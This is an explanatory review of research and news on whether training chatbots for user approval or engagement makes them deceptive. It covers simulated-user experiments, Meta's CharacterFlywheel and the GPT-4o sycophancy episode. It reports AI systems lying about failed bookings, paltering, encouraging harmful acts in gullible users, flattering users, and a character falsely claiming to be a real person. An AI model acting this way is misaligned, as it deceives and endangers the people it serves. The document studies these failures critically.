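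Customers also made worse purchases when the chatbot misled them with true statements, which is called paltering, or made claims without evidence. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase from −1, for a product that lacked the feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it, and gave 0 to customers who bought nothing. Paltering went with a score about 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. Claims without evidence went with a score 0.58 lower before training and 0.53 lower after. These results are less reliable than the yes/no results, because human annotators hardly agreed with one another about which answers were misleading, although the language model that supplied the labels matched the majority of annotators in 70–90% of cases.

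This experiment is closer than most to training a chatbot for engagement, because the shop assistant was rewarded for approval within a conversation. But it was not rewarded for making the conversation longer or bringing the customer back.

### When only a few users are easy to mislead

In an earlier experiment, a bot learned to lie about things its users couldn't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it to produce more responses like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

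In one setting, a user asked the bot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the bot mentioned it. In training, the bot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

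In another setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who told a therapy bot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A small minority, described as gullible or overdependent on the bot, approved when it encouraged them. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the bot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

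The bot identified gullible users from clues about their character. The effect remained when the descriptions no longer said outright that these users were gullible. This makes the problem hard for a developer to find. If the bot misleads only that 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two misleading ones, and a test whose questions reveal nothing about the user may contain none.

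When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training distorted the reasoning as well as the reply. In the shop experiment, the model's measured beliefs seemed to remain intact after training. The two results are compatible because a model can read a product table correctly and still produce a bad argument for giving harmful advice.

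The main weakness is that language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues chose how those users would react. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit gullible users, if such users exist and reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real users reward such answers. Only the booking task directly tested for lies; the other tasks mostly measured harmful encouragement or extreme agreement.

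Real chatbots use thumbs-up ratings as one of their signals, but these conversations had only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried optimising over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short conversations. They expect better training methods to change this, but so far the result does not support the idea that optimising over more steps makes a bot more deceptive.

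### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that compete for public attention: sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each message from a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. Then 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal profiles, picked the version they preferred.

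El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, they trained a model to imitate the versions that won. In the other, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments on both versions. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

The table covers the second method. A gain of 5 points means readers chose the trained model's message over the original model's 55% of the time instead of 50%. "False content" is the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or as disinformation, after comparing them with the source. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with readers described only by demographics such as age, education and income.

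| Contest and model | Gain (points) | False content | Relative change | Gain, second audience | Change in false content, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | +7.8 | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% | +7.1 | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | +4.9 | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% | +7.1 | +2% |
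| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | +5.7 | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% | +5.8 | −3% |

The best-known result, a 189% increase in Qwen's disinformation, sounds more alarming than the counts behind it. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items per contest, so the number of false posts rose from about 17 to 49. The increase is too large to be chance, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check for disinformation. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance.

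Before training for either audience, the original Qwen model produced disinformation in 1.66% of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, which suggests how much the rate can vary by chance. El and Zou report error margins for repeated runs of the fact-checking model, but these don't cover variation between batches of posts.

Winning more readers didn't always require more falsehood. Llama's social media posts became less false with both audiences, although readers preferred them to the original model's. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average across both models and both training methods. The evidence for an increase in falsehood is strongest for Qwen's posts, and with the first audience the other results also pointed fairly consistently toward an increase.

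The paper's abstract pairs some figures from different training runs. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain was measured in Llama and the increase in disinformation in Qwen. Both sales figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

The false details were often small. A source article said a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, but one trained model's post said 80. Another trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A reader who sees only the post or the sales pitch cannot detect either mistake.

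Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the gain with simulated readers. This supports using simulated readers to estimate what people like. But El and Zou acknowledge that people who can check claims against other sources may penalize invented claims more than these participants did.

The social media contest is about attention, so its reward resembles engagement. But the setting is quite different from a chatbot's, because the readers compared finished posts and never talked to the model that wrote them.

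### A reward built from Reddit votes

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) measured approval using real people's upvotes and downvotes on about 400,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit. It labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. A 1-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict this label from the conversation, and was right 71% of the time on new comments.

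Scott and Roberts then used this reward model to train six language models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on ordinary chat prompts and another on Reddit conversations. All six models trained on ordinary chat did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. These models had no direct exposure to Reddit comments during this training, so they can't have copied false claims from them. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward itself conflicts with truth.

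The paper describes the decline as consistent across all conditions, but the three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA when trained on Reddit conversations. Sycophancy fell in most of the models trained on ordinary chat, so a model can evidently become less accurate without agreeing with its users more.

Scott and Roberts did not test a different reward for comparison, so the training process itself may have caused some of the damage. They also started from models without the usual training as assistants, and the benefits they were looking for turned out to be small. Scores for recognising humour started at about 0.50 and reached at most 0.535.

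Reddit votes are closer to a real engagement signal than a simulated customer's opinion is. But they come mostly from onlookers, who may reward a witty reply that didn't help the person who asked. Votes also don't show whether anyone continued the conversation.

### Warmth as a possible route to error

Meta's heart-trained chatbot became more cheerful, and a change of tone might itself affect accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, without any reward for approval. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

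The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the model and test. After training, the average error rate rose on every test:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjustment for the model and test, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher overall than the originals'. The difference was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The range in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than the average for questions without emotions or mistaken beliefs.

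Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

- They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone probably didn't cause the warm models' errors.
- Warm responses were shorter, and shorter responses contained more errors. After adjustment for length, warmth still added 6.99 points.
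- The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad multiple-choice and mathematics tests, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test.
- Instructions to be warm, without any extra training, also reduced accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently.

The cold-style check is the most convincing because it changes the style but keeps the same conversations. It doesn't fully isolate warmth, though, because the cold responses were also more concise and direct.

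In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, most models answer that the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. Its friendlier reply left out a correction that could matter a great deal.

A warm model can also add a false claim to a correct answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of the study, includes an example in which a warm model was asked where Yves Saint Laurent was born. The model correctly answered Oran, Algeria, then added the "fun fact" that his family had moved to France when he was six months old. In fact, he grew up in Oran. A grader who checked only the birthplace would mark this answer correct, so error rates on such tests may miss false additions, which matter a lot for a chatbot meant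 to be interesting.

Rewarding a chatbot for hearts might make its tone warmer, and a warmer tone might lead to more errors. The cheerful chatbot at Meta supports the first step, and the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports the second, but neither study tested both steps together. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not measure whether people talked to the warm models for longer. Their warm models had learned by imitation, so training that rewarded both warmth and accuracy might give a different result.

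### Null results and a disputed study

The shop assistants' dishonesty barely showed up on general tests. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8b hallucination tests from the TrustLLM benchmark before and after approval training. Its average score fell from 0.44 to 0.43, where higher is better. Its sycophancy score rose only from 0.685 to 0.700. Either the training did little damage to truthfulness outside the shop setting, or the tests didn't reproduce the conditions that made the assistant lie.

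Both explanations have some support. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that misleading language did spread to other consultancy scenarios, but it increased by only about 8 to 10% there, compared with roughly 27 to 58% in the shop. Williams and colleagues likewise found that public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even for bots that behaved badly in the setting where they were trained. A developer who relies on general tests could therefore miss a serious problem in the product.

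*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers or computer programs were correct. The study reported that training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Williams and colleagues, who had used only simulated users, cited this result as a sign that similar effects occur with real people.

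Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll was also one of the two lead authors of the 2024 study on gullible users, so at least one of the critics takes the risk seriously.

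In the version on ICLR Blogposts, the three say they don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They corrected only one experiment, and a failure to find an effect there doesn't prove that none exists. But the study they corrected had been the main evidence for the claim that human approval, rather than simulated approval, trains models to deceive, and it is now weak evidence.

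Since 2024, the case has become stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The shop experiment linked false claims to approval more precisely, and the Reddit experiment used real votes. However, the evidence that chatbots target a small minority of gullible users still comes from simulated users.

### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Reward or training target | Comparison | Measure of truth | Result | Main weakness | Closeness to engagement in conversation |
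|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, shop assistants | Simulated customer's satisfaction | Same models before training | Claims against a product table | False yeses up from 11.8% to 67.9% (Llama-3-8b) | Simulated reward; customer couldn't check | Moderate: short dialogue, approval only |
| El and Zou | Simulated readers' choices | Same models before training | GPT-4o check against the source | Mostly more false content, but less in Llama's posts | Low rates; results vary with the audience | Low to moderate: attention, but no dialogue |
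| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Same models before training | Whether the bot lied about a booking | Bot learned to lie; harmful advice aimed at gullible users | Researchers designed the users' reactions | Moderate: a real type of signal, one or two turns |
| Scott and Roberts | Predicted Reddit votes | Same models before training | TruthfulQA | Worse in all six models trained on ordinary chat; better in three trained on Reddit | No comparison with another reward | Moderate: real votes, mostly from onlookers |
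| Ibrahim and colleagues | Imitation of warm responses | Original and cold-trained models | Questions with known answers | Errors up by 7.43 points | No reward for approval or engagement | Low: tests only a possible side effect |
| Chandna and colleagues | Human feedback training, with bugs corrected | The original study's result | Correctness of the model's output | No evidence of learned deception | Corrected only one experiment | Low: judgments of task answers |

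The first two results probably differ because the truth is disappointing more often in one task than in the other. A shopper who needs 8K resolution has asked about one feature, so if no television has it, every honest answer will disappoint them. Someone writing a sales pitch can choose from many attractive facts, so a false claim adds less. A chat about lions is more like the pitch, because it can draw on many surprising facts. A user who asks a companion chatbot whether it has missed them is closer to the shopper, since the answer they hope for may be false.

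## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions trained for engagement

Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta produced fifteen versions of a language model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues call the process CharacterFlywheel. They trained the model to be engaging and tested every public version on real users. Most versions raised engagement. The team did not measure whether the characters' statements were true, so the evidence on truthfulness comes from exam-style tests and a few indirect signs.

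Users can create their own characters by writing a name, traits and instructions. Nie and colleagues contrast these characters with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. In their view, a social chatbot needs to hold an engaging, human-like conversation more than it needs to know everything.

### How one version led to the next

Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

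1. The team collected recent conversations, removed private or unsafe material and thinned out near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be opening turns.
2. Paid annotators read two possible responses and chose the more engaging one. They also flagged unnecessary refusals and formulaic replies, and rewrote some of the bad ones.
3. The team trained reward models on the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up.
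4. Existing models wrote several responses to each real prompt. If the best one scored above a threshold, it went into a training set, and the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate it. This step is known as rejection sampling.
5. Reinforcement learning pushed the model further towards responses with high rewards.
6. A week-long A/B test compared the new version with the current one, and conversations with the deployed version supplied data for the next round.

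The main reward was therefore an annotator's opinion of what is engaging. Users' behaviour affected the models mostly through the A/B tests. The reinforcement learning scored one response at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so unlike the training of Google's animal bot, it gave no credit for later turns. A question that kept someone talking for ten more minutes was reinforced only if the reward model scored the question itself highly.

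Training the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations, rather than from older ones, raised depth (defined below) by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The reward models also quickly became less accurate on newer conversations. On conversations like those in its training data, the newest reward model agreed with annotators 74% of the time when they judged finished conversations and 67% when they chatted with the character themselves. On batches collected after the reward models were trained, agreement fell to 56% to 62% for finished conversations and 50% to 55% for live ones, where guessing would give 50%.

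### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters. For user i and day d, let Y be 1 if the user engaged that day and 0 if not. The user's score is the average over the D days of the test,

Ȳᵢ = (1/D) Σ Yᵢ,d,

and breadth is the average of these scores over all users in the group. Someone who chats on two days out of seven scores 2/7.

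Depth is how much people use the characters if they use them at all. With Sᵢ as the user's total activity in the week, such as messages sent,

depth = (Σ Sᵢ) / (number of users with Sᵢ above zero).

For each metric, the lift is the percentage by which the group with the new version exceeds the group with the old one. For example, if the group with the old version chatted on an average of one day a week, a breadth lift of 8.8% would mean that the group with the new version chatted on about 1.09 days.

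Because depth leaves out inactive users, it can rise even when nobody talks more. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20, so depth is 11. If a new version drives away 25 of the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 14, a lift of 27%. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

### What the A/B tests found

Meta launched the characters publicly on 29 July 2024, after seven versions. The table covers the next eight, with 95% error margins in brackets. The last two columns show the reward model's win rate, or how often it scored the new version's response above the old version's on the same prompts.

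| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
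| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. By their detailed figures, seven raised depth but only six raised both, because version 8's breadth fell slightly, though well within the margin of error. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly raised both. Breadth never fell significantly, so the large gains in depth probably don't come from light users leaving.

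Some of the gains came from pictures rather than from what the characters said. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute its 1.7% lift in breadth to that feature. Version 10 could also send them without being asked, which contributed to its lift.

A week is also a short test for a product that people may use for months, and users may try a new version simply because it is new, which would inflate its results. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes how a test can also underrate a new model, because users who have learned not to ask the old one for something may take a while to discover that the new one does it well. If people had given up asking Meta's characters factual questions, for instance, a week-long test would barely register an improvement in accuracy.

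In Li's mathematical model, a chatbot can also improve its overall figures by steering users towards requests that suit it, without answering any request better. A character might increase depth by turning small talk into role-play, if people tend to continue role-play longer. Meta's reinforcement learning scored single responses, so it wouldn't reward this directly, but choosing versions by A/B test could still favour it.

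### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12 higher than the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, the biggest improvement of any version, but real users sent it fewer messages. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, version 12 scored higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. They say reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot into kinds of response that the reward model could not score reliably. The split between the two win rates supports this, because a real improvement in conversation should mostly carry over from users' prompts to testers' prompts.

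The two measures could also disagree because a win rate compares both versions on the same prompts, while in an A/B test each version influences what its users ask next. In Li's example, two models write usable emails equally often when the request is routine, but one writes more excellent ones. Its users then trust it with harder emails, so its success rate over two turns is 81.1%, against 86.7% for the worse model. Something similar may have happened with version 12, but it wouldn't explain the low win rate on internal traffic, which also comes from fixed prompts.

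After this failure, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues say that the later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. A strict 65% limit would have blocked both version 14, which had the largest lift in breadth, and version 11, which came before the limit and had the second largest lift with a win rate of 66.5%.

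Excluding version 12, versions with a higher win rate on user traffic mostly had a larger lift in breadth, up to a win rate of 68.1%. The reward model seems to have been a useful guide up to some point and then abruptly stopped being one, which fits Goodhart's law. But one failure isn't enough to show where that point lies or whether it would be the same for another reward model. The internal win rate looks like the better warning sign, since only version 12 fell well below 50% on it. The team now also treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning sign.

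### Why the team stopped optimising thumbs-ups directly

The team had also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-ups largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better, but they turned out to be poor targets for reinforcement learning.

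One problem was the timing of feedback. Suppose a user asks a character to help plan a birthday party, and the character first asks how many guests are coming. The user types "twelve", gets a full plan and gives it a thumbs-up. Training on thumbs-ups then rewards the long answer and not the question that led to it. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up models came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions.

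A reward for replies would instead encourage questions about missing details, because a reply such as "twelve" counts as a success. Discouraging these questions could make a chatbot less truthful, because it would have to guess the details, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the reward models learned to score flattery and farewells highly. Han and colleagues had the same problem with farewells when they rewarded hearts. Their reward model also penalised some justified refusals, and filtering its training data with a safety classifier hardly helped.

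Thumbs-ups were also more common in some activities than in others, for example in romantic role-play than in making images. If, hypothetically, users approved 4% of responses in one activity and 1% in another, a model could predict approval fairly well by recognising the activity, without learning what makes a response good. Lastly, the models relied too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which is weak evidence about the latest response.

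Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of the reward for reinforcement learning. They still used predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up to help rank candidate responses during rejection sampling, which is a weaker form of pressure. Han and colleagues, by contrast, kept hearts in that reward but recommended giving them a low weight.

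### Cheerfulness, stock phrases and emojis

The characters became more cheerful, with the share of positive responses rising from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. About half of that rise came before the public launch, so public users' reactions can't have caused all of it. Annotators may have found upbeat responses more engaging. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmer models made more factual errors. But positive sentiment isn't quite the same as warmth, and nobody tested whether Meta's more cheerful versions were wrong more often.

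The characters also overused certain phrases, including "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). When the team removed such phrases from training examples and prompts, repeated phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

Emojis were harder to control. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input, so emojis could not affect the reward. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. They therefore began to clean up the prompts as well as the reward model.

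Copying would explain why emojis persisted, but not why they increased. The reward model may have given higher scores to lively wording, which tends to come with emojis. Suppose 30% of lively responses contain an emoji and only 5% of flat ones do. If training raises the share of lively responses from 50% to 90%, the share with an emoji rises from 17.5% to 27.5%, although no emoji ever reaches the reward model.

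The covariance relation implies that false claims could spread in the same way if they tend to appear in wording that the reward model scores highly.

The long-term trend in emoji use is unclear. Nie and colleagues describe a spike in versions 11 and 12, but their results table shows emojis in about 16% of responses from those versions, down from 28% in version 1.

### Did the characters become less accurate?

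Standard tests provide the only direct evidence on factual knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and ARC Challenge contains school science questions. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and MBPP tests programming. The table compares the base model with version 7, the last before launch, and version 14, the last with published scores.

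| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GPQA | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

Version 7 did worse than its base model on every test here. Nie and colleagues call the losses in general knowledge modest and conclude that their training did not catastrophically damage the model's general abilities. That seems fair for MMLU and ARC Challenge, but the drops in harder mathematics and programming are large.

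Some of the gaps may come from differences in how the tests were run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the base model's 83.6% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while Nie and colleagues label their comparison as having none. With no examples but with step-by-step reasoning, the base model scored 86.0%. The MBPP scores also seem to come from different versions of the test. The GPQA figures match, so the 7.4-point drop there is a safer comparison, although that score also moved by several points from one chatbot version to the next.

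Even a real drop wouldn't show that training for engagement was the cause. Version 7 came before the public launch, so its training data came mostly from annotators and internal testers. Any fine-tuning can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, and the team didn't train a comparison model on similar conversations without rewarding engagement.

The later versions are evidence against a simple trade-off between engagement and benchmark scores. Between versions 7 and 14, while the A/B tests showed the largest gains in engagement, MMLU rose by 5 points and GPQA by 4.9. Even version 12, which overfitted its reward model, scored 85.1% on MMLU. The team had mixed Llama's original training data into the fine-tuning to protect such scores, which probably helped. Programming scores, however, kept getting worse.

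A more basic limitation is that exams test what a model can answer when asked a clear question, not what a character says in the middle of a flirtation or a ghost story. After training, Liang and colleagues' shop assistants could still read their product tables correctly but told customers something else. Meta's characters might likewise keep their knowledge but use it less.

Nie and colleagues used eleven measures to monitor responses in production. These cover length, lists, emojis, sentiment, preachiness, repetition, formatting, refusals and obedience to instructions, but not factual accuracy. Their annotators judged which response was more engaging, and the team found that training for this worked even when annotators disagreed. They caution that tasks needing factual precision may require stricter agreement.

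Unnecessary refusals to users fell from 48.8% of responses in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15. The overall drop made the characters more useful. But a refusal is truthful by the strict standard, so fewer refusals also meant more answers that could be wrong, and the team couldn't tell how many were because it didn't measure accuracy.

### A character that said it was real

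Meta's internal rules for its chatbots didn't require accuracy either. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, quotes the rules, which were written for the staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots. They allowed a chatbot to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Meta said it was revising the rules, but it had not changed the provisions on false information when the article appeared in August 2025.

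The document also did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had become easily confused after a stroke, was chatting on Messenger with a Meta character called "Big sis Billie". He repeatedly asked whether she was real. The character said she was, gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries.

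LaMDA's developers had exempted remarks made in character from their rules on sources, which makes sense when both sides know they are playing. Wongbandue didn't know this, although the chat carried an "AI" label and opened with a warning that messages might be inaccurate. His daughter told Horwitz that he probably wouldn't have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't said it was real.

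The case doesn't show that engagement training caused the false claim. Meta had written Billie as a confidante and elder sister, and a language model playing a human character may say that it is human without further encouragement. It's also unclear whether Billie ran on a CharacterFlywheel model. But a count of messages sent would not have revealed the problem, because it would have gone up each time Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real.

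## ChatGPT: flattery, teaser endings and a stray reward

Meta's team kept thumbs-ups out of the reward for reinforcement learning, partly because models trained on them scored flattery highly. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By spring 2026, users had noticed that ChatGPT also often mentioned goblins and ended replies by hinting at a tip it had withheld. OpenAI has traced the flattery and the goblins largely to rewards used in training. It announced a fix for the endings but gave no cause, so most explanations of them come from outsiders.

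### The flattery and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the news station KRDO, another user said they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and the bot answered, "I am so proud of you." Fortune describes the bot encouraging a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

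Much of this flattery would pass a fact-check. "I am so proud of you" contains no medical claim, but a person might take it as a reason to stay off their medication. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified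 the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not publish the weights or explain what the primary reward measured, but invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
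|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, the total reward is no longer higher for the candid answer, although the primary reward still is. The primary reward's protection against flattery weakens well before that. In the idealised form of training described earlier, with k at 5, the odds of a candid answer over a flattering one grow by a factor of 2.7 when the thumbs reward has no weight, but by only 1.35 when it has 20%. A team that tested the thumbs reward at 20% without other changes might see no harm, and another change that favoured flattery slightly could then reverse the result.

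OpenAI is less certain about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the checks didn't stop the launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without live users, generally looked good, and the people who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in tone. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress over time and not to block a launch.

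The A/B tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also a training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them from test users whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering, so OpenAI could not have used those ratings to tell which had happened.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' unfavourable impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

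By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. If it keeps to this, it could block a model that misleads users even if they prefer it.

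### Return visits and earlier versions

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" without listing them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

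The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics outweighed these concerns. This is good evidence that return visits counted in HH's favour. It is less clear how much return visits mattered compared with users' stated preferences, since HH did well on both.

OpenAI used return visits to help choose among finished models, but the reporting doesn't show that it rewarded them during training. The disclosed reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An A/B test among a handful of versions usually shapes a model's behavior far less than reinforcement learning, which scores individual responses throughout training. But the test can still favor a version that learned flattery from another reward.

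The rollback also didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which preserved gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had counted GG among the updates that were "too sycophant-y and annoying". He and other leaders had been getting emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reward was only added in April, so it can't have caused the behaviour already present in March.

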